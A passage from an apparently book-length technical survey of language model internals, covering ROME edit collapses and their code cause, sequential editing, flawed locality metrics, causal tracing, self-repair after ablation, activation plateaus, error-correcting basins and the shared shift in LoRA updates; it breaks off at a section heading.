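Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to insert false statements from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 such statements for testing edits. Each edit started from the original model. Most left GPT-J intact, but 85 of them, or about 0.4%, raised its perplexity above 1,000, as did 77 edits to GPT-2-XL and 21 to Llama2-7b. Three other editing methods caused no such collapse with a single edit.

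The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,391. Its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 51.9% on a two-choice test of physical common sense and from 49.5% to 26.2% on a four-choice test of how a passage continues, both close to chance. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61.4% to zero.

The usual check for side effects, called locality, tests whether the edited model's outputs on unrelated questions have changed. Because it compares only a few short completions, it can pass a model that can no longer write and fail one that is otherwise fine, as two edits to GPT-2-XL show. One changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. The model passed the locality test with a score of 1, but its perplexity was 6,274.74 and it scored 54.6% on the common-sense test. The other edit moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. The model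 failed the locality test with a score of 0, although its perplexity was 68.38 and its common-sense score was 70.8%, both almost the same as before the edit.

Perplexity separated these cases much better, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a quick test for collapse. They also compared the weights of two edited copies of Llama2-7b. The edit that caused the collapse had changed the matrix far more than the harmless one.

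### Two versions of the same key

Nothing in ROME's formula explains why a few updates should be so large. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for a reason in the method's objective without success, then found one in its published code. The code used the averaged key k in some places and, in others, a key u taken from the prompt alone, without any random text in front:

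W′ = W + (v − W·u) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹u)

If the two keys are similar, this makes little difference. But kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive, while kᵀC⁻¹u can be close to zero if u points in a very different direction. In the earlier example, if k is still (1, 1) and u is (1, 0), the denominator falls from 1.01 to 0.01, which makes the update 101 times as large for the same numerator. The edited matrix still produces exactly v for the input u, so the edit succeeds on its own prompt. For the input k, which represents the same name after other text, the change is 101 times what it should be.

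Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator had an average size of 0.04 in the edits that caused collapse and 9.60 in the others. The numerator was only about twice as large in the edits that caused collapse as in the others.

Nearly all the harmful edits to GPT-2-XL and GPT-J concerned a subject that was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The key u therefore came from the first token, while the code calculated k with random texts before the subject, which moved it to a later position. First tokens also have unusual activations in these models. When the researchers put other text before the prompts that had caused collapse, the abnormal keys became normal. Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoid the problem because their tokenisers put a special marker at the start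 of every text, but they also collapsed when the researchers removed the marker.

The 21 harmful edits to Llama2-7b follow another pattern, with subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." Yang and colleagues left these unexplained. A similar mismatch between keys is plausible, because full stops are among the tokens where the model produces massive activations, and the text before a full stop may affect whether it produces one there.

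Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapse. For the edits that had ruined GPT-2-XL, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 70.71, compared with 68.77 for the unedited model. But only 5% of these edits now took effect, because the new value was stored under the averaged key, while test prompts that began with the subject still produced the other key. Putting random text before the test prompts as well made all the edits work, though only 17% carried over to paraphrases.

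Gupta and colleagues tested two corrections on GPT-J, one that used the averaged key throughout and one that used the plain key throughout. Both performed slightly better overall than the original code in 5,000 separate edits, and the updates with the averaged key were orders of magnitude smaller. A programming inconsistency thus caused these collapses, which the researchers call disabling edits. The collapses show how sensitive a model is to one oversized change in one matrix, but not that changing a single fact inevitably endangers the rest of the model.

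### Many edits in succession

In practice, facts keep changing, so an editor would have to change the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues tested repeated edits with the 107 facts that had caused collapse in at least one model. For nearly every combination of method and model, the model collapsed within 60 edits. With ROME's original code, 107 ordinary edits left Llama2-7b's perplexity at about 37.5, but editing these 107 facts raised it to about 10¹¹.

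With the corrected code, the model no longer collapses suddenly, but it still deteriorates over many edits. Gupta and colleagues found that after 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% with the original code. However, the score for neighbouring facts was 59.5, whereas it had been 80.6 when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model.

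Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain this deterioration by how fast the weights can grow. Many methods calculate each update without regard to earlier ones. If every update can have a size of up to c, the total change after t edits can reach c·t. Newer methods add the keys of past edits to a matrix like C, which makes each new update smaller. That matrix grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits, so update number i has a size of about c/i, and the total is at most about

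c · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) ≈ c · (0.58 + log t)

For 10,000 edits, this is about 9.8c instead of 10,000c.

A third option is to calculate the best single update for all the edits together, starting from the original weights. The total change then stays below a fixed limit, however many edits there are. Liu and colleagues derive a formula that reaches the same result one edit at a time, using a running matrix and the original weights. The two results match exactly only if the changes in one layer do not alter the targets for another.

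These limits assume that keys and the corrections to their values stay within a fixed size. When a model begins to fail, its activations may grow, which makes the next updates larger and the failure worse. In one case, the weights grew sharply after about 6,000 edits, even though the method took past edits into account. Accuracy on the edited facts and on a general language test fell at the same time.

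With the new formula, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of the facts after 10,000 edits, and its score on a broad knowledge test was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000. The edits worked on paraphrases only 49% of the time. The locality score was only 8.8%, but it was already as low as 11.3% after 1,000 edits, and it is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score on the same test.

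### Letting edited models write their own answers

Success rates also depend heavily on how researchers ask for the new fact. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. The edited models answered 38.5% correctly on average, while standard tests of these methods give about 96%. The average includes one method that almost never worked. A corrected version of ROME reached 58.5%.

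Standard tests make the task easier by supplying the correct earlier tokens of the answer, as a perplexity test does, and by cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer. To measure the effect of the cutoff, the researchers let Llama-3-8b write freely and had another model judge the answers.

| Method | Output cut to the length of the correct answer | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
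| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 20.2% |
| ROME | 95.4% | 47.8% |
| MEMIT (ROME spread over several layers) | 88.6% | 46.1% |

The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". An instruction before the question helped them stop, and with it ROME reached 55.6%, but its accuracy was then lower even when the output was cut short. Evidently, an edit can make the right words very probable without enabling the model to use them in an ordinary answer.

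After 1,000 successive edits with the corrected ROME, each of three models answered only 0.1% of the questions correctly. Gupta and colleagues got a much better result for GPT-J, partly because they only checked whether the new answer was more probable than the old one. This difference in testing cannot explain the whole gap, since models edited with ROME also scored only 3% to 11% under the easier standard conditions. The models and facts were different too.

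Newer editing methods are more stable, but edited models still reason poorly from the new facts. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit, which confines its updates to directions that hardly affect a sample of existing knowledge. After a long series of edits, Llama-3.1-8B gave the new answer 69.5% of the time, but it scored only 8.6% on questions that required reasoning from the new fact, such as those that asked for the relation in reverse.

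Editing was harder in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. AlphaEdit succeeded on 46% of the facts in that model, and the reasoning often returned to the old fact even when the edit had produced the correct next token. A method that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt succeeded on 90% without changing any weights, though the longer prompts make each answer slower. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that repeats earlier edits while making new ones, and reports that the model applies the edited facts better to new questions, even after 5,000 edits.

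Ren and colleagues propose a geometric reason for the damage. Along some directions, a layer's activations hardly vary, so even a small edit can be large compared with the normal variation. If c is the change along a direction and r is the typical size of activations along it, the relative change is

R = |c| / r

If the usual size r is 0.001, a change of 0.01 is ten times as large. Over a series of edits, success rates tended to fall as R, the relative size of the change, rose. The rank correlation was −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT. For AlphaEdit, it was only −0.20 and not statistically significant. But more edits would increase R and reduce success even if neither caused the other. A large relative change also does no harm unless later layers respond to its direction, and the researchers acknowledge that a high R does not by itself mean the model will fail.

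### Why locality scores miss the damage

Locality tests can also give contradictory results when they average over many questions, not just in individual cases like the Motion and Vanderbilt edits. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and varied λ, which controls how strongly MEMIT protects other knowledge. The first two measures in the table are standard. One records whether the model's answer exactly matches the dataset's answer, and the other whether the old answer is still more probable than the edit's new one. The last column gives the share of unrelated questions for which the most probable next token stayed the same.

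| Setting | Exact match | Old answer more probable | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| λ = 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| λ = 15,000 (usual) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| λ = 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 74.1% |

At the usual setting, almost a quarter of the top tokens changed, but the exact-match score was higher than before any editing. One reason is that these scores compare the model's output with a dataset's answers instead of with its output before the edit. On a second dataset, the unedited model's output agreed with the dataset's answer on only 33% of the unrelated questions, and even for those, the wording matched exactly just 0.5% of the time. For the rest, it makes little sense to test whether an edit preserved the dataset's answer, because the unedited model never produced it.

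The researchers also ranked ten editing methods on both datasets. The two rankings were almost unrelated under the standard measures (average rank correlation 0.10) but agreed well under measures that compare the model before and after editing (0.82). These before-and-after measures are better, but they look only at the first token after a question, and a changed token may begin an equally good answer.

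### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. This method adds noise to the subject's embeddings and then restores one original activation at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks contributed more there than attention did, which suggested that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact. ROME's success in editing such blocks seemed to confirm this.

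If this reasoning is right, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and tried a ROME edit at each. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

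ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits in the last layer. The other experiments are less open to this objection. They covered four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, even when the task closely resembled the tracing experiment.

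Causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, but an edit elsewhere can still alter the answer, so Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Because every block adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition in one layer may override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle feed-forward block could store any fact.

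Choosing the layer separately for each fact could still be useful. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) does this with a statistical measure of dependence and reports up to 14% better average accuracy than existing methods. It also restricts the direction of its updates, so the choice of layers may account for only part of the gain.

The same problem arises for behaviour that involves more than one fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a model with seven billion weights and 1,024 attention heads. They selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a vector computed from those activations made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same at 16 random heads was much less effective. This would usually count as strong evidence that the selected heads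 control truthfulness.

But the vectors came from the same statistics used to choose the heads, so they could have favoured the selected ones. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets were often as effective as the selected one, and both came close to the result of training all the layers. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked just as well alone. None of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

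The selected heads did keep a small advantage when the model had to choose between fixed answers instead of writing its own. They may therefore have some connection to the model's ability to distinguish true answers from false ones, even though many other heads can make its writing more truthful.

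## Why most changes do little: compensation and stable regions

Wang and Veitch found that several unrelated attention heads could each make a model's answers more truthful. Conversely, when researchers remove a head that clearly contributes to an answer, the answer often hardly changes, because later parts of the model compensate for much of the loss.

### Compensation

To measure this response, researchers compare what a component contributes with what the model loses without it. The final residual stream is the sum of all the components' outputs, so a token's logit is also a sum, as long as the divisor S in the final normalisation stays fixed:

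logit = (u·C₁ + u·C₂ + … + u·Cₙ) / S

where C_i is the output of component i and u is the token's vector in the output matrix. The term u·C_i/S is the component's direct effect. Ablating the component reveals its total effect, which also includes every change that follows in later blocks.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of ablating blocks in a Google DeepMind Chinchilla model with 32 layers and seven billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays, and measured the change in the logit of the model's most probable next token. To ablate a block, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later blocks may also depend on the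 missing output.

The difference came from two changes in later blocks. When the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 added more to the token's score than before, which they call the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the score of the most probable token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention blocks in early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them did a lot of damage because later blocks depend on them.

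Some models are trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout teaches models to compensate for missing parts. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates, so its compensation must have some other cause.

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement to single attention heads and to ordinary text. They define

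self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head's contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. A head usually matters on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. For the same head, it also varied widely between tokens, from almost none to overcompensation, where the correct token's logit was higher without the head.

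Part of this repair comes from normalisation, which can raise the remaining logits when an ablation reduces the residual stream's norm. Ablation tends to reduce the norm because the output of a head that strongly favours the correct token usually points in a similar direction to the other components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they call this a rough guide.

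Individual neurons account for another part of the compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last feed-forward block offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons normally counteract the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The neurons involved differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

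### Opposition already present in the intact model

In this example, removing the head doesn't switch on a backup component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the signal behind the answer. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value on one statement towards the value on its opposite, instead of removing the neurons.

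Let λ be +1 at a neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on the opposite statement and 0 halfway between. A backup that switches on only after a failure would contribute nothing until λ had fallen to some level. The contributions of later components instead followed roughly straight lines:

contribution = own + γ·λ

If own is 0.4 and γ is −1, the component contributes −0.6 in the intact model and +0.4 when λ is 0. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but a researcher who saw only these two numbers might conclude that a backup had taken over. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded clearly to the signal, and 52 of these had a negative γ. The lines also predicted contributions at two intermediate values of λ that the researchers had not used to fit them.

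Another problem with zeroing a neuron is that it can reverse the neuron's signal instead of removing it. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. On the true statement, setting the activation to 2 removes the signal (λ = 0), and setting it to 1 reverses it (λ = −1). Setting it to 0 gives λ = −2, which reverses the signal at twice its normal strength.

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. The new evidence doesn't settle this, because it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words connected with truth or falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 30%, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, but reversing a neuron's signal doesn't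 necessarily do so.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes two separate responses in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads one by one, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the predicted token almost stopped doing so. The researchers then hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads while leaving it available to the rest of the model. The suppressing heads still changed, but the backup heads hardly responded. Changes elsewhere in the model must therefore help trigger the backup heads, and a count of direct connections would miss this.

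Whole layers can also oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Two unrelated random vectors with 4,096 coordinates usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

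The researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition to test whether the next layer responds to it. Doubling the addition made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it could make the next layer add a vector in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the network.

They also calculated how a layer responds to a very small change Δ in its input. If the part of its response that lies along Δ is r·Δ, then the amount that continues in that direction is

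Δ + r·Δ = (1 + r)·Δ

The layer erases the change when r = −1 and enlarges it by half when r = 0.5. For the strongest parts of the previous layer's addition, r clustered around these two values. It was negative in about 3,000 of the 4,096 perpendicular directions, so the next layer at least partly counteracts a small change in most directions. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation.

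### Why a small ablation effect can mislead

Suppose two heads can each add 2 to the correct token's logit, but the later head does so only if the earlier one hasn't. Removing only the earlier head doesn't change the logit because the later one replaces its contribution, and removing only the later head doesn't change it because that head wasn't contributing. Removing both lowers the logit by 2. Removing one head at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant, even though the logit depends on having one of them.

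A block's direct effect can also be misleading. If a later block always subtracts what the block adds to a logit, even a large direct effect is a poor guide to the block's influence on the final answer. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the total effect of an ablation without checking what changed downstream. The same caution applies to the Mistral model that kept its multiple-choice scores after eight attention blocks were removed. Its scores show that it could perform as well without those blocks, but not how much they contributed when they were present.

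Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Ablation is more likely to give misleading results for components of borderline importance, particularly when self-repair compensates for some components much more fully than others.

### Activation plateaus

The output also barely changes when a researcher moves the residual stream slightly away from its usual value, but it changes quickly beyond some threshold. The range before this threshold is called an activation plateau. *Activation plateaus* describes the same pattern when the activation is moved from its value on one text to its value on another. The output changes little for most of the way, with a sudden "phase change" somewhere in the middle.

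Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied this by blending the activations of two texts. If A and B are the residual streams at the last token of each text after the first layer, the blend is

A + α·(B − A)

with α running from 0 to 1. They inserted each blend into the model's run on the first text and measured how far the final residual stream moved. One pair of texts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". In a Qwen2 model with half a billion weights, the output stayed close to that of the first text, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. When the texts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate.

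Janiak and colleagues interpret each flat stretch as part of a stable region and conclude that texts with similar meanings often share one. Dividing each curve by its own total change weakens their comparison, because a pair whose outputs hardly differ then spans the same scale as a pair whose outputs differ greatly. The contrast between similar and dissimilar texts was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

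The evidence on model size and training is broader, covering 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts. In the OLMo and Qwen2 families, the jump was steeper in larger models. The curves were almost straight before training and became steeper as it progressed. This sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Maps of the area between three activations showed a smooth gradient at the start of training. Later maps showed a few areas of nearly uniform output, with borders that grew narrower.

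Janiak and colleagues measured a continuous distance in the residual stream, so these plateaus cannot be an effect of marking answers right or wrong. That kind of marking partly explained the flat basins that Chen and colleagues found when they moved the weights. On the way from one text to another, hundreds or thousands of gates in a feed-forward block changed sign while the output typically jumped once, so each region does not correspond to a fixed pattern of active neurons.

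Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, but they used rotations at constant length instead of blends, so the Gemma exception may depend on the model version or the method.

Giglemiani and colleagues found that plateaus in GPT-2 small are flatter around real activations than around random points with the same mean and covariance. They also built artificial activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Random combinations of these directions did not behave like real activations. Imitations that also matched how often the directions occur and the angles between them came closer. Moving a real activation towards one of these imitations caused a jump after a distance of about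 22 on average, compared with 21 towards another real activation and 26 towards a random point. The imitations still had less pronounced plateaus around them than real activations did, so plateaus depend on more than which directions are present.

### Superposition and error correction

One explanation for plateaus assumes that a model represents more concepts than its residual stream has coordinates. If each concept has its own feature direction, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps produce a false reading of about √100/64 ≈ 0.16 on an absent feature.

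A false reading of 0.16 is easy to distinguish from a true reading of 1, but errors could accumulate if each layer used such readings to calculate new ones. According to the theory of computation in superposition, the network has to prevent this by suppressing small readings while preserving large ones, so it should respond more to a push along one feature direction than to an equally strong push divided between two.

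Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction on Gemma-2-9B. They took the residual stream after layer 2, at the last token of 30 short web texts, and rotated it towards a chosen direction. At each angle they measured how far the stream moved in the second-to-last layer and took the median over the texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median response crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the lower of the two maximum responses.

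They then repeated the rotation towards mixtures of the two directions. If the pure directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂, and a mixture breaks it at α, they fit the exponent p in

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

where φ sets the proportions of the mixture. At 0 degrees the mixture is all first direction, at 90 degrees it is all second, and at 45 degrees it is even. The sines come from the formula for rotating an activation at constant length.

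If p is 2 and both directions are equally sensitive, mixing makes no difference, because cos²φ + sin²φ is always 1. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to go further than a pure direction. For an even mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2. Writing s for sin α divided by the sine of the pure directions' angle gives

2 · (s/√2)^p = 1, so s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For wealth and gender, the fitted p was 2.40. With equal sensitivity, s would be 2^0.083 ≈ 1.06, so the even mixture would have to go 6% further, measured by the sine of the angle, to leave the plateau. If the pure directions left the plateau at 30 degrees, the even mixture would leave it at 32. The difference approaches its maximum of 41% as p goes to infinity, where the model would respond only to the larger of the two components.

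| Type of direction | How the researchers obtained it | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between texts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Most active directions in the dictionary | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | Search for directions with the largest downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
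| Random | Uniform draw from all directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |
| Principal component | Directions along which real activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |

The median for contrastive directions was 2.30. The most important control is the random differences, which match the statistics of real activations. Their interval is well below the interval for contrastive directions but overlaps the interval for MELBO, so the evidence for MELBO is weaker. Contrastive directions also gave values above 2 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison of all six types in those models.

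Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0. This suggests that a true feature direction could have a higher p than the approximate directions used in the test. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The network differs from a language model in many ways, so its values are a check on the method and not an estimate of p in Gemma.

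The results support the claim that models respond specially to some directions associated with concepts, but they don't show that a model has more features than dimensions. The contrastive test used only 33 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a network whose feature directions were all perpendicular could also have a separate threshold for each feature.

A direction with a high p is not necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that otherwise did not behave like features. They also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a general robustness learned in training. Alternatively, the model may move disturbed activations back towards the curved region that natural activations occupy, without correcting each feature separately.

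### Natural activations and separate basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of this region in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They drew a circle through an activation, centred on the origin so that every point had the same length, and passed its points through one or more layers. At each point they measured how much the layers lengthened the vector and how far the output moved for a small step along the circle. They call an area a basin if the output moves little there, meaning that the layers bring neighbouring points relatively close together.

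Researchers compared natural activations with synthetic ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The strictest comparison used synthetic activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. At many layers, the natural activations grew moderately in length while the synthetic ones shrank. An activation can shrink only if the vector the layer adds points partly in the opposite direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance in so many dimensions.

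A simple cutoff on growth distinguished natural activations from synthetic ones well. At the best layer, its score was 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. This score is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen natural activation above a randomly chosen synthetic one, so guessing would give 0.5. In Qwen, the same test scored only 0.621 at layer 4 and 0.478 at the last layer.

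In a second test, the researchers traced circles through pairs of activations. A circle through two natural activations usually crossed two basins with a barrier between them, where a small step changed the output much more. Two synthetic activations generally lay in the same basin. On 128 new pairs per model, barrier height separated natural pairs from Gaussian pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.984, and from pairs made by shuffling coordinates between natural activations with scores of 0.980 to 0.996.

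Matching the mean and covariance therefore does not reproduce how a model keeps natural activations apart. This also helps explain why random points have weaker plateaus in GPT-2. In Llama, the growth in length of synthetic activations approached that of natural ones over successive layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. However, growth in length is an indirect measure, and an activation whose growth becomes more typical does not necessarily regain its original meaning.

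Some basins correspond to recognisable properties. In maps of Llama's activations for English, Chinese and Greek text, each language had its own basin, and the English one was the largest. Finlayson and colleagues also found that steering from English to Chinese worked better when they chose the steering strength so that each activation landed in a basin. This is evidence that the basins affect what the model writes. The study did not establish whether very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, lie in separate basins or on a continuous surface, though the latter is possible.

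### From gradual correction to a sudden jump

A series of mild corrections can produce both the flat areas and the abrupt boundaries. Suppose 0 and 1 stand for the centres of two neighbouring basins, x is a position between them, and each layer moves x to

x_next = 3x² − 2x³

This is a simplified illustration, not a formula fitted to a model. It leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, moves positions below 0.5 towards 0 and moves those above 0.5 towards 1.

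| Starting position | After one layer | After three layers | After five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.04 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.96 | more than 0.999 |

No single layer has an abrupt effect, but layers that shrink differences near either centre must enlarge them somewhere in between. Near 0.5, each layer multiplies a small difference by 1.5, so five layers multiply it by 7.6 and ten by about 58. This fits the observation that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement.

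The effect of a change depends on where the activation starts as well as on the size and direction of the change. Moving x by 0.2 from the centre of a basin has almost no lasting effect, but the same movement from 0.4 to 0.6 takes it into the other basin. A perturbation can therefore leave the output unaffected on most texts but completely change it on a few whose activations were already close to a boundary.

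Noise spread over all the weights may shift many activations slightly without moving most of them out of their stable regions. Removing a critical weight can cause a much larger shift. In the earlier example of a spike with two large coordinates, removing the weight that produced one of them rotated the first token's normalised vector by about 63 degrees, which could move the activation out of its stable region.

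Extrapolating from small changes is also unreliable. In the simplified model, if x is moved from 0 to 0.3, less than a thousandth of the change remains after five layers. If x is moved twice as far, to 0.6, it ends up at 0.97, almost at the centre of the other basin.

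## Constant pushes: fine-tuning updates and steering vectors

A large enough push in a suitable direction is all it takes to move an activation into another basin, and fine-tuning often seems to do little more than provide that push. Fine-tuning can change millions of weights, but much of their effect on the activations amounts to adding the same vector for every text.

### The shared part of a LoRA update

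LoRA, which worked much better than training only the critical weights, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains an addition to it:

W′ = W + B·A

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, for a total of only 65,536 entries. A maps the matrix's input z to eight numbers, which multiply the eight columns of B, so the addition is always a combination of the same eight vectors, whatever the text.

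Gröger and colleagues split this addition into two parts. If μ is the average of z over many texts and ΔW stands for B·A, then

ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

The first part is the same for every text, and the second varies from text to text and averages to zero. Suppose the rank is 1, A is (1, 1), and the input is either (5, 1) or (5, −1). LoRA then adds B's single vector multiplied by 6 or by 4. The shared part is 5 times the vector, and the varying part is plus or minus the vector.

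The researchers trained rank-8 LoRAs for 18 models and 17 tasks, including questions about common sense, school science and law. At the last token of each question, they compared the change in the residual stream with its average over all questions. The mean cosine was 0.91, but a LoRA with random weights reached 0.84, so the high cosine is not strong evidence for a constant push. When inputs have a large average in common, as in the example, almost any update will add similar vectors to all of them.

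LoRA had raised average accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. With only the shared part, the models kept 85% of that gain, or about 10.6 points. With only the varying part, they kept 61%, or about 7.6 points. The percentages add up to 146, rather than the roughly 100 expected if the two parts did separate jobs, so either part can produce much of the gain without the other.

Two other ways of removing the shared part left 84% and 75% of the gain. The results also changed when Gröger and colleagues calculated the average, μ, over every position in the prompt instead of only the last. The shared part alone then kept 70% of the gain, and the varying part alone kept 93%. The experiments show that a constant push is enough to produce most of the gain, but they don't show that a trained LoRA depends on one.

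If a constant push is enough, we should be able to train one directly. A shift adapter does this by adding one learned vector to the residual stream after each layer, at every position of every text. Its average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter has 43,008 trainable numbers and the LoRA has 9.2 million.

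Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, reached only 71.8%. It can make any change that LoRA can, so its lower score must come from the 500-step training procedure.

### Selecting an ability or adding one

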